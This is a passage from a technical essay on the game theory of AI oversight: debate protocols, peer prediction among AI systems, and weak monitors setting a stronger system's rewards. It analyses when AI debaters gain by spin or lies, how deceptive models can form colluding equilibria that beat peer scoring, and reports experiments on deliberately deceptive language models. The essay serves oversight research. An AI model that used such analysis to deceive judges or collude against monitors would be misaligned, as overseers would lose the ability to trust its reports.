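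For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds to it. They show that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε*. For a 95% guarantee with *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, the approximation must be close enough that both sides are within about 0.00004 (0.01 divided by 256) of their best payoffs, and each of the two conditions on the argument may fail on at most that same share of questions.

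They suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if training has failed. This check is reliable only if the estimator has learned to reply well, because otherwise the prover can also earn a high reward by lying to it.

### Why a safe strategy may not be the one a debater chooses

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Either player can guarantee itself an even chance of winning by tossing its coin. But a player that thinks it knows what the other will show expects to do better by acting on that guess. Every choice is rationalizable, and a player that acts on a wrong guess loses for certain.

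A debate can contain a game like this even when honesty is the only maximin strategy. Suppose Alice can argue honestly or use one of two tricks to defend a false answer, and Bob has time to prepare for only one trick. The table shows Alice's chance of winning, using invented numbers.

| | Bob prepares for trick 1 | Bob prepares for trick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest argument** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Trick 1** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
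| **Trick 2** | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Honesty guarantees Alice 0.6, and any strategy that sometimes uses a trick guarantees less. Alice is therefore honest in every Nash equilibrium, as Irving and colleagues hoped. Yet the deletion procedure removes nothing. Trick 1 is a best reply if Alice expects Bob to prepare for trick 2, and trick 2 is a best reply if Alice expects Bob to prepare for trick 1. Bob, in turn, would prepare for whichever trick it expected. If Alice uses trick 1 when Bob has prepared for trick 2, the judge accepts a lie 90% of the time.

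Honesty is best for Alice only if Alice thinks the chance that Bob prepares for trick 1 is between 37.5% and 62.5%. Deletion would remove the tricks only if honesty won more than 90% of the time. An honest debater can use the maximin argument to work out how badly it can do, but the judge can't use it to conclude that the debater will be honest.

The 3/5 guarantee has the same gap. It holds if the debater arguing for the right answer uses the honest strategy, but a debater that only wants to win may think another strategy is more likely to succeed. For example, Alice may be arguing for the right answer and expect Bob to overlook a careless step. If she takes that step because it looks more likely to win, and Bob notices it, she loses a debate she would probably have won by being honest.

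### A rigorous judge or a credulous one

The maximin argument also held the judge's rule fixed. In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters can query an "oracle" for how humans would judge any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this may attribute too much power to AI systems, and asked whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

Their protocol shows how exact the debaters' knowledge of the judge might have to be. When *K* is 1, Alice loses a disputed step if the probability Alice states differs from the raters' by 1/600 or more. If Alice honestly says that 75% of raters see a flaw when 76% do, Bob can win by objecting, although an error of that size could change the probability of the final answer by at most one percentage point. Measuring agreement this finely would take about 20 million samples of human judgement for one step, so the protocol's constants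 are meant for the proof rather than for practice.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* treats the judge as a parameter of the game rather than a player. Debaters that do not know this parameter are uncertain about their own payoffs. In the following illustration, which is not a published result, each debater chooses between honest argument and spin, and the judge is either rigorous or credulous. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

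| | Rigorous judge | Credulous judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest argument against spin** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Spin against honest argument** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Both use the same style** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a debater thinks the judge is rigorous with probability *p*. Against an opponent who uses spin, the debater wins with probability 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p* by arguing honestly and 0.5 by using spin. Against an honest opponent, it wins with probability 0.5 by arguing honestly and 0.7 − 0.6*p* by using spin. The advantage of honesty is 0.6*p* − 0.2 in both cases, so honesty is best exactly when *p* is above 1/3, whatever the debater believes about its opponent.

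Now suppose Alice puts the chance of a rigorous judge at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.2. Alice argues honestly and expects to win 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 78% of the time. Bob spins and expects to win 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 58% of the time. Their expectations add up to 136%, so the game is not zero-sum by their own estimates, although one of them wins exactly when the other loses. Irving and colleagues expect a debate to end when one side resigns because it no longer thinks it can change the judge's mind, but neither debater has a reason to resign while both expect to win.

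If Alice also put the chance at 0.2, both would spin, even if the judge was rigorous. The judge would then hear no honest argument, so her rigour would not help her. In this game, honesty depends only on what the debaters think of the judge.

A debater could instead ignore probabilities and prepare for the worst combination of judge and opponent. Honest argument then guarantees a 30% chance of winning, and spin guarantees 10%. The debater does best by arguing honestly two-thirds of the time and using spin otherwise, which guarantees about 37%. If it knew which judge it faced, it could guarantee 50%. Caution therefore lowers the chance of winning that the debater can guarantee, and still does not make the debater fully honest.

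### What the overseer can do about the judge

The overseer does not need to know *p* exactly. If she knows that each debater puts the chance of a rigorous judge at 0.4 or more, honesty has an advantage of at least 0.04, and deletion removes spin in the first round. This assumption is a modest belief restriction, since it limits what each debater believes about the judge but not what the debaters believe about each other.

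If she sends a random 40% of debates to rigorous judges and tells the debaters so, this bound may still fail, because it has to hold after a debater has used every clue about which judge it faces. Suppose the wording of a question points to the right kind of judge 60% of the time. After a clue that the judge is credulous, the chance of a rigorous one falls from 40% to about 31%, and the debater spins. If rigorous judges heard 70% of debates, debaters would stay honest as long as the clues were right no more than 82% of the time.

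Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may be better than one. In this example, a panel does not lower the threshold. If the judges are drawn independently from a pool in which a share *p* is rigorous, each votes for honest argument over spin with probability 0.3 + 0.6*p*. The majority is more likely to favour honesty than spin only if this probability exceeds one half, so the threshold stays at 1/3. If the judges are all of the same kind, as copies of one AI model might be, a panel of three raises the threshold to about 38%, and a very large panel raises it to 50%. Extra votes make a credulous panel more likely to favour spin, as well as making a rigorous panel more likely to favour honesty.

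Improving the worst judge helps more. If honest argument beats spin before a credulous judge with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5. At 0.5, honesty is never worse than spin, and it is strictly better for any debater that thinks the judge might be rigorous. Above 0.5, honesty is strictly better whatever the debater believes, just as the 25% audit made honesty best for the answerer. The overseer then needs to know how her weakest judge responds to the most effective spin, rather than what the debaters believe about the judge.

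She can also replace the judge's discretion with a published rule. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. Each economist argues for one side and must submit four historical examples, which the politician can verify. One side has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician does not know which side has more. Both can find four, so the politician learns nothing from the mere fact that each economist submitted four.

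One solution is to rank all sets of four examples at random, announce the ranking beforehand and let the higher-ranked submission win. Each economist should then submit the highest-ranked set it has, whatever it believes about the other's evidence. The better-supported side has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so on average the wrong side wins 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist could submit just one example, the wrong side would win 8 times in 40, or 20%.

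When each economist knows which examples the other has, Heckett and Conitzer can make the error much smaller, below 0.0035%. The politician randomly marks some sets as preferred and draws a random winner in advance for each pair of preferred sets. The better-supported side can almost always find a preferred set that beats everything its opponent could submit, but it has to know which examples its opponent has to find it.

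When a debater does not know its opponent's evidence, giving more evidence to the side that should win can make verdicts worse. Heckett and Conitzer show this with a game based on rock-paper-scissors. Each side has one available move, and the side that should win always has the move that beats the other's. In this case, some rule for picking the winner makes no errors. If the side that should win can instead choose any of the three moves, it can no longer infer its opponent's move from its own, and every rule sometimes picks the wrong winner.

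These rules require arguments that the judge can verify and pick the side with more of them, which may be the wrong side. Even a judge that both debaters understand can reward a wrong answer. In the "feature debates" of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the debaters reveal facts one at a time, and each earns more the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate. Suppose a software patch is sound only if it passes five independent tests, the judge gives each test a 50% chance of passing, and each debater may reveal two facts. If the patch is sound, one debater can reveal two passed tests, while the other can reveal only irrelevant facts. The judge then estimates a 12.5% chance that the other three tests pass and the patch is sound. Both debaters know that the patch is sound, but each earns the most by answering 12.5%.

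The same debaters will give different answers if they disagree about the judge's starting point. A debater that thinks the judge gives each test a 90% chance expects her final estimate to be 0.9³, or 72.9%, so it gives that answer. In general, a debater rewarded in this way reports the median of its beliefs about the judge's final estimate, which may be far from its own view of the patch.

The paper on feature debates also suggests a test that does not require knowing the debaters' beliefs. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' payoffs considerably, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But the order makes no difference in the patch example, so a debate can pass this test and still give a badly wrong answer.

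### What if the opponent cannot find the flaw?

Even when both debaters know exactly how the judge will react, they may disagree about which flaws each of them can find. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an honest answer wins half the time. A false but appealing answer wins 80% of the time if the opponent misses its flaw, and never if the opponent finds it. A debater that thinks the opponent will find the flaw with probability *c* expects the false answer to win with probability 0.8(1 − *c*), so it expects to do better with the honest answer only if *c* is above 0.375.

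A mistake about the opponent's ability does not always mislead the judge.

| Opponent's real chance of finding the flaw | Chance the debater expects | Debater's choice | How often the judge accepts the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Honest | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | False answer | 8% |
| 20% | 90% | Honest | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | False answer | 64% |

When the opponent is strong, a debater that underestimates it usually loses, and the judge gets the right answer anyway. The worst case is a debater that correctly believes its opponent is weak. A debater that is honest only because it overestimates a weak opponent could stop being honest as it gains experience. An overseer who mainly wants correct verdicts should therefore measure the opponent's real ability to find flaws before she worries about its reputation. As with the audit, she should measure this ability on the flaws that are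 hardest to find.

Differences in ability can also distort a debate even when neither debater misjudges the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* predicts that stronger debaters will win even from positions that favour their opponents. It also notes that a losing debater may complicate the argument to make the outcome less predictable, as human players do in Go.

The theorems treat the debaters' abilities differently. Doubly-efficient debate allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power, but the debaters must be able to produce a full argument that humans could check. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator never has to locate a flaw. A prover that is certain its opponent can't find the false range gains almost nothing from that certainty, because the estimator can spread its doubt over all ten ranges. Obfuscation helps the prover only if it expects to spot errors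 in the estimates.

The estimator may need considerable computing power to rule out such errors. The bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove on the number of operations, including calls to the prover, contains the factor *q*2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five and about 11 billion for ten. They assume that *q* is a fixed constant, so an overseer who relies on the theorem must keep each split small, which makes the debate deeper and lowers the guaranteed reward.

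An honest prover can also lose, even when it knows a claim is true, if the only arguments it can find for the claim are unstable. The estimator can then assign the same cautious probabilities as it would to an obfuscated lie, and the protocol rejects the claim, which errs on the side of safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and debate only the claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

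### From winning debates to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, 2025) combines theory with empirical evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present their protocol as a contribution to the theory, and say that the full sketch has many more gaps to fill. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe the argument as connecting success in debate to honesty, given further assumptions about training and deployment. They add that debaters can still choose which true claims to present, and how, even when the verdict is correct.

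The connection between success and honesty depends on what the debaters believe about the judge. In the example with two kinds of judge, a debater that puts the chance of a rigorous judge at 40% during training argues honestly. If something in deployment lowers its estimate to 30%, it spins, although its goals and abilities have not changed. Its record of honest wins would not reveal this, because they all came from debates where honesty was the better way to win.

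An overseer could test for this weakness by running debates on the same questions while varying what the debaters learn about the judge. She could, for instance, tell some that a careful expert will decide and others that a hurried reader will, then compare their arguments. If the arguments get worse when the debaters expect a weaker judge, the safety case has to include evidence about what the debaters will believe in deployment. The safety case can rely less on such evidence if the arguments stay equally honest under every description the debaters find credible.

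## Can AI systems discipline one another when their beliefs are unknown?

Debate needs a judge whose verdicts provide some information about the truth. If the overseer has nobody who can judge an answer, she could ask several AI systems the same question and score each one's report by how well it fits the others' reports. Computer scientists and economists developed this method, called peer prediction, for reports that nobody can check, such as product reviews. A system's best report then depends on what it expects the other systems to say, rather than on its beliefs about a judge.

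### A type space for AI agents

The 2026 framework of Bergemann and colleagues describes each AI agent by the actions it can carry out, its payoff for every state of the world and combination of actions, and its belief hierarchy, which covers the state and the other agents' abilities, payoffs and beliefs. Without a common prior, agents may disagree with the designer about how likely each of these is, but not about how their later signals depend on the state and on everyone's types.

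Each agent first reports its type. The designer then privately sends each agent a plan for what to do after each signal it might receive. The agents get their signals and act, and their rewards can depend on all the reports, all the actions and the state. The rules must deter an agent from lying about its type, from ignoring its plan, and from lying to get a plan that it then ignores.

Bergemann and colleagues say they want mechanisms that do not depend on the fine detail of higher-order beliefs. But because they leave robust full implementation aside, their result on peer scoring shows only that the rules have at least one good equilibrium, and the same rules may also have bad ones.

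### Scoring one report against another

Suppose an agent's type tells the designer what the agent believes about the other agents' types. She can then treat its report as a forecast of theirs. Write *β*[*t̂ᵢ*](*t̂₋ᵢ*) for the probability that the type agent *i* reports would give to the types the others report. Agent *i*'s reward is

Λ × (2*β*[*t̂ᵢ*](*t̂₋ᵢ*) − ‖*β*[*t̂ᵢ*]‖²) − *u*[*t̂ᵢ*]

if all the agents act as the designer intended, and −∞ if any of them does not. Here Λ is a positive number that she chooses, ‖*β*‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities, and *u*[*t̂ᵢ*] is the payoff that the reported type would get from the actions.

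The part in brackets is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating its true probabilities. Subtracting *u* cancels whatever an honest agent would gain or lose from the actions themselves. If the others are honest, an agent with beliefs *β* lowers its expected score by Λ‖*β* − *β̂*‖² when it reports a type with beliefs *β̂*. The lie may raise the rest of its payoff, but by at most some amount *M*. If the squared distance between any two types' beliefs is at least *δ*, honesty is optimal whenever Λ ≥ *M*/*δ*.

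This is the argument for Proposition 7, which states that the designer can implement any rule the agents are able to carry out, regardless of what the agents want. The argument relies on rewards being free and unlimited. Bergemann and colleagues regard the result as a benchmark, similar to a 1988 theorem about auctions by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean.

The designer needs a finite list of possible types, and each type must be certain that the other agents' types are on the list too. No two types of an agent may have the same beliefs about the other agents, so she has to rule out the possibility that a well-meaning system and a harmful one believe the same things about their peers. She must also know what each type believes. In the model, a type's definition includes its beliefs, but an overseer of real systems would have to measure them.

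The measurement may have to be very precise. Suppose one type thinks there is a 50% chance that its only peer is highly capable, and another puts the chance at 51%. The squared distance between their beliefs is 0.0002, so if *M* is 1, Λ must be at least 5,000. An agent scores best by claiming to be the listed type whose beliefs are closest to its own, so if the first type really puts the chance at 50.6%, it scores better by claiming to be the second.

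### Two types, H and L

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two agents and a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In state 1, both agents have type H. In state 0, one agent has type H and the other has type L, and each agent is equally likely to be the one with type L. The human gets 1 if both agents' actions match the state and 0 otherwise, but each agent prefers action 1 in either state. The human therefore orders action 1 only if both agents report H.

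An H agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent is H, while an L agent is certain the other is H. The scores before multiplying by Λ are as follows.

| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports H** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports L** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying, while an L agent expects 1 and 7/9, respectively. Honesty is better by 2/9 for both types, and the human gets her maximum payoff of 1.

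### What if an agent doubts the other's honesty?

The paper stops at the honest equilibrium. The calculations below are not in it, and they assume that both agents obey orders about actions.

An agent's own type does not appear in the table of scores. It matters only because it affects what the agent expects the other to report. If an agent thinks the other will report H with probability *p*, its expected score is 1/9 + 2*p*/3 from reporting H and 2*p* − 1 from reporting L. H is the better report when *p* is below 5/6, and L is better when *p* is above that. The threshold is halfway between the two types' beliefs of 2/3 and 1.

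So an H agent lies if it thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that the other agent will report H. It could lie even if it expects other H agents to always tell the truth, as long as it thinks an L agent would lie more than half the time. An L agent lies if it thinks an H agent would lie more than one time in six.

The deletion procedure removes no reports here. An agent of either type may believe that the other will report H regardless of type, in which case its best report is L, or that the other will always report L, in which case its best report is H. Both reports are therefore rationalizable for both types, even though each agent's beliefs about the other's *type* are exactly what the designer assumed. A larger Λ does not help, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

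Assuming equilibrium does not help enough either, because honesty is only one of several equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Agents' average scores | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents are honest | 2/3 each | 1 |
| Both report H with probability 5/6, whatever their type | 2/3 each | 1/2 |
| One always reports H, the other always reports L | 1/9 and 1 | 1/2 |
| L types report H, and H types report H with probability 3/4 | about 0.65 each | 13/32 |

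When both agents report H with probability 5/6, each is indifferent between its two reports, so neither gains by changing. Their reports carry no information, and the human does no better than if she had ordered the same action every time. The average score is the same as under honesty, and H agents do better than they would if everyone were honest. In the equilibrium where one agent always reports H and the other always reports L, each agent strictly prefers its own report. In the last equilibrium, the reports mislead the human, and she would do better to ignore them.

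The assumption about obedience also matters. Both agents receive the −∞ penalty if either disobeys, so an agent that expects the other to disobey believes it will be penalized whatever it does, and the penalty gives it no reason to obey. In this example, the designer could avoid the problem by penalizing each agent only for its own action.

Preventing lies about types requires some outside evidence. Suppose the overseer can verify an agent's true type in a randomly chosen 1% of cases. She could give the peer score only in those cases, multiply it by 100, and compare each agent's report with the other agent's verified type rather than the other agent's report. Honesty would then be strictly best whatever each agent expected the other to say. The scheme would still depend on what the agents believe about each other's types, and it would require verification, which peer scoring was meant to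 avoid.

### Can honesty be the best-paid equilibrium?

Multiple equilibria have been a problem for peer prediction since Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original mechanism in 2005. In that mechanism, each agent reports a private signal. The designer, who knows the common prior, converts the report into a forecast of what a randomly chosen peer will say and pays the agent according to a proper scoring rule. Honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, but other equilibria often pay agents more.

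In an invented example, two evaluators each privately approve or reject an answer. An evaluator that approves thinks there is an 80% chance that the other also approves, and one that rejects thinks there is a 40% chance that the other approves. The Brier rule here pays each evaluator 1 minus twice the squared error of the forecast implied by its report. Honest evaluators earn 0.63 on average. If both always report "approve", each earns 0.92, and neither gains by switching.

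Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, show how to reverse this ranking when there are two possible signals. By choosing a suitable scoring rule and slightly modifying the mechanism, the designer can generally give the honest equilibrium a higher payoff than every other equilibrium. They assume that signals are positively correlated, so that an agent with a given signal thinks others are more likely to have it too. The example with H and L falls outside their result, because an H agent thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, which is lower than the 3/4 it would assign without knowing its own type.

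The designer can achieve less if she does not know the prior. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that in a large class of mechanisms, agents can never get a strictly higher reward from honesty than from certain equilibria in which they relabel the signals. For example, all the evaluators might say "reject" when they approve and "approve" when they reject. At best, the designer can reward honesty as much as relabelling and more than any other symmetric equilibrium, and Kong and Schoenebeck provide a mechanism that does so.

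Paying agents more in the honest equilibrium gives them a reason to prefer it, but each must still expect the others to play it. Experience with people is not encouraging. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gao and others in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. Kong and colleagues add that the task took little effort and that the experimenters had not told participants about the honest equilibrium.

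### A weak model as the expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The overseer doesn't need to know what each model believes about the others, because a separate model, called the expert, supplies the forecasts. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps score.

In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to illustrate that better-informed people can predict what less-informed people will say, but not the other way round. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, how many times does it turn? The right answer is four, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that others will say three, but someone who believes it is three is unlikely to guess that others will say four.

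The algorithm compares the models' answers in pairs. For each pair, the expert twice estimates the probability of one model's answer, the target, first without seeing the other model's answer, the source, and then after seeing it. The source earns

log Pr(*target's answer* | *source's answer*) − log Pr(*target's answer*),

added up over all targets and experts. In one illustration, three models answer a question about the law of evidence, and one of them, Eve, justifies its choice with a story about a mind reader. Seeing this answer lowers the expert's log-probability for another model's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, which costs Eve 16.4 points. To help the expert, the prompt also includes three earlier questions with the models' answers.

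Their first theorem assumes that all the models and experts share a common prior, which the algorithm does not need to know. Honest answers and honest forecasts then form a Bayesian equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. In equilibrium, a participant's expected score measures the mutual information between its answer and the others', which is how much an expert can learn about them from that answer. Distorting an answer cannot increase this information.

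The theorem makes the same claim about the experts' scores, but the proof covers only the participants, and the claim fails for experts. An expert earns more when answers are easier to predict. If all the participants always gave the same answer, the expert could forecast it with certainty and earn 0, the highest possible score. The expert would earn a negative score if the participants answered honestly and their answers varied.

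The result for participants also requires an expert that adjusts to how they actually behave. Suppose the expert in the example with two evaluators always assumes they are honest, so it uses the probabilities of 80% and 40%. Two evaluators that always approve then earn 0.18 each, while honest ones earn an average of 0.08. If the expert knew they always approved, it would learn nothing from an approval, and both would earn 0.

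With the expert that assumes honesty, an evaluator does best to approve whenever it thinks the other evaluator is more than 61% likely to approve, whatever its own opinion. Both reports are therefore rationalizable whichever opinion it holds, as in the game with H and L.

### Models with different worldviews

Qiu and colleagues consider the shared prior unrealistic, since developers may train models on different data. In their second theorem, each participant and each expert has its own prior, drawn independently from one population of priors. The theorem requires two limits on these priors. *I*₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and *L*₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. If *L*₀ is 0.7, for instance, no prior gives an answer more than about twice the probability that another prior gives it.

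The proof uses a variant of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With enough participants and experts, there is a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that honesty is an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than *ε* by deviating.

With *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 2, *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.05 and four possible answers, the stated bound requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Even this may be too few, because the proof refers to a term that contains *ε*² where the stated bound has *ε*. If *L*₀ is 1, that term alone is about 7,660. An *ε* of 0.1 is also not always negligible, because in the example with two evaluators, an evaluator that always approves loses only about 0.13 on average when the other is honest.

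The main experiments used between 2 and 16 participants, often with a single expert. Results improved with more participants and more experts, which is consistent with the theorem, but its guarantee does not cover groups this small.

The participants do not all have to know the population of priors. Qiu and colleagues remark that each may have its own view of it, because if the others are honest, whether honesty is best for a participant depends only on its own beliefs. This removes one common-knowledge requirement, but each participant must still expect the others to be honest.

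A larger pool also can't correct a participant's unusual beliefs. Suppose an evaluator privately rejects an answer but thinks there is a 70% chance that any other evaluator approves it, while the experts on average put that chance at 40%. The evaluator expects to score better by approving, even if all the others are honest, no matter how many there are. The proof doesn't treat such a participant separately because it averages over the priors that participants might have.

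### Experiments with language models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and used the answer keys only to measure results. In one experiment, they damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it by training it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The only expert had 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the model.

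The heaviest deceptive training cut the model's accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2%, and the repair raised it to 43.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss. After the lightest deceptive training, accuracy was 43.1%, and the repair raised it to 47.7%. Training on scores from a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify deception by telling some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, even above 100 times. They suggest that a weak expert, like a juror who can't work out a case alone, has to rely on what a witness says, so the difference between a helpful witness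 and a misleading one is clearer.

When Qwen models with 7 billion parameters took part, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a half-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. In a separate test of whether the scores tracked correct answers, the correlation was 0.19 with the half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge that rated the answers directly reached 0.24. An overseer who has a reasonably strong judge she trusts may therefore do better to use it.

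When Qiu and colleagues averaged the results by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy also varied, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. But an expert chosen this way for mathematics may fail on questions whose answers the overseer does not know.

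The tests with several deceivers bear most directly on what happens when systems distrust one another. With four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies. When two or three of the four copies were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive.

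With the small expert, Qiu and colleagues also calculated how each participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored higher overall in every group, even when most of the others were deceptive. This is encouraging because it suggests that honesty may sometimes be the best reply to dishonest peers, which the theorems do not guarantee. However, the prompts asked each deceiver for a convincing falsehood but did not ask them all to tell the same one, and a shared lie would make their answers better predictors of one another.

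In most tests the deceivers were following a prompt, and in one the deceiver was a model that had learned to mislead human raters during ordinary training. The experiments show that a weak expert can often detect certain kinds of deception. Because none of the deceivers was trying to maximize its peer prediction score, the experiments don't show how systems would behave if they learned to compete for it.

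In their slides, Qiu and colleagues propose large and diverse groups as a remedy for both collusion and information that only one system has. If a system knows that it alone has noticed a flaw in an argument, it gains nothing by reporting the flaw, because the report does not help an expert predict anyone else's answer. They call the remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". The lack of incentive to report private information is a serious problem for an overseer, because a strong system is most useful when it notices what the others miss.

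### Rewards that depend on disagreement

Peer scores reward reports, but Bergemann and colleagues also study a scheme that uses one agent's *actions* to discipline another's. This scheme has only one equilibrium. Two agents see the state *θ* and each chooses a number. The human wants both numbers to equal *θ*, but agent *i* wants its own to equal *θ* + *bᵢ*, where *bᵢ* is a bias that the human doesn't know. It is common knowledge that the biases lie on a particular downward-sloping curve through zero, so they have opposite signs and each agent can work out the other's bias from its own.

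The human pays each agent according to the difference between the two numbers. That difference reveals the biases, and she can design the payments to cancel them. For every pair of biases and every state, the resulting game has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which each agent misses *θ* by *η*/2 times the gap between the biases. The human chooses *η*, so she can make the error as small as she likes.

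The paper does not address which choices are rationalizable here, but the case *b*₂ = −*b*₁ is easy to check. The payments then amount to a penalty of (1/*η* − 1)/2 times the squared difference between the two numbers. If an agent expects the other's number to be higher by 1, its own best choice rises by (1 − *η*)/(1 + *η*). This is always less than 1 in absolute value, so if the choices have upper and lower limits, each round of deletion narrows the possible choices until only the equilibrium is left.

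Greater accuracy requires more rounds of reasoning. With *η* = 0.1, each agent misses by a tenth of its bias in equilibrium, and it takes 23 rounds of deletion to shrink the range of possible choices to 1% of its original width. With *η* = 0.01, each agent misses by only a hundredth of its bias, but the same narrowing takes 231 rounds.

The scheme also depends on what the agents believe about each other's biases. Suppose the biases are 0.5 and −0.5, but each agent is certain that the other shares its bias and that this is common knowledge. Each then expects the other to choose the same number as itself, sees no disagreement to avoid, and chooses its own favourite. However small *η* is, both miss by 0.5, as they would without the payments. Bergemann and colleagues say that how to design such rewards when the biases do not lie on a known curve is an open problem.

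## Can a weak monitor safely set a stronger system's rewards?

The coupled rewards in the previous section worked because the two agents' biases lay on a known curve. A human who knows less about a system's bias might rely on a second AI to detect it, perhaps by reading the system's reasoning. This monitor can be much weaker than the system, since it doesn't have to do the system's work. But it may have a bias of its own, so the human has to decide how much power to give it.

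Bergemann and colleagues study this problem with a human, a strong actor and a weak monitor. The state *θ* is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The human's ideal action is *θ*, the actor's is *θ* + *b*, and the monitor's is *θ* + *w*. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that player's ideal. The monitor sees the actor's bias *b* but never the state. It decides how to regulate the actor before the state is realized, and the actor then sees the state and acts. Without the actor, the human's best fixed action is 1/2, which gives her an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

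### Approval, permissions or rewards

The human could limit the monitor to approving or rejecting the actor. If the monitor approves, the actor takes its preferred action and the monitor's loss is (*b* − *w*)². If it rejects, the action is 1/2 and the monitor's expected loss is 1/12 + *w*². An unbiased monitor approves any actor whose bias is at most 0.29 in either direction, just as the human would, so the actor doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be useful. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues more generally that delegating every decision to an AI requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational despite moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable.

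A biased monitor can approve an actor that is worse for the human than one it blocks. With *w* = 0.1, it approves actors with biases from about −0.21 to 0.41. It therefore approves an actor with a bias of 0.4, which causes the human a loss of 0.16, and blocks one with a bias of −0.25, which would have caused her a loss of only 0.0625.

The human could instead let the monitor choose which actions to permit. If the actor wants higher actions than the monitor does, the monitor sets a cap of 1 + 2*w* − *b*. This equals its own average ideal action over the states in which the cap binds. If the actor wants lower actions, it sets a floor in the same way. When *b* and *w* differ by less than 1/2, the monitor's expected loss is

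(*b* − *w*)² − (4/3)|*b* − *w*|³,

and the human's is that amount plus

2*w*(*b* − *w*)(1 − 2|*b* − *w*|) + *w*².

When they differ by more, the monitor leaves the actor no discretion and imposes the fixed action *w* + 1/2.

The monitor has the most authority if it can write the actor's reward schedule. It then adds a reward of −2(*b* − *w*)*a* for action *a*, which shifts the actor's best choice from *θ* + *b* to *θ* + *w*. The monitor loses nothing and the human loses *w*², whatever the actor's bias.

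For a monitor with a bias of 0.1, these formulas give the human the following expected losses.

| Actor's bias | Approval | Permission set | Free choice of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

A biased monitor can only do harm by intervening when the actor is unbiased. If the monitor can only approve or reject this actor, it approves. If it can choose the permitted actions, it forbids all those below 0.2, and if it can choose rewards, it raises every action by 0.1. When the actor is badly biased, the monitor's ability to correct that bias matters more than the monitor's own bias. If the actor has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and otherwise none, the human does best by letting the monitor only approve or reject when *p* is below about 9%, choose permitted actions when *p* is between there and about 12%, and choose rewards when *p* is higher.

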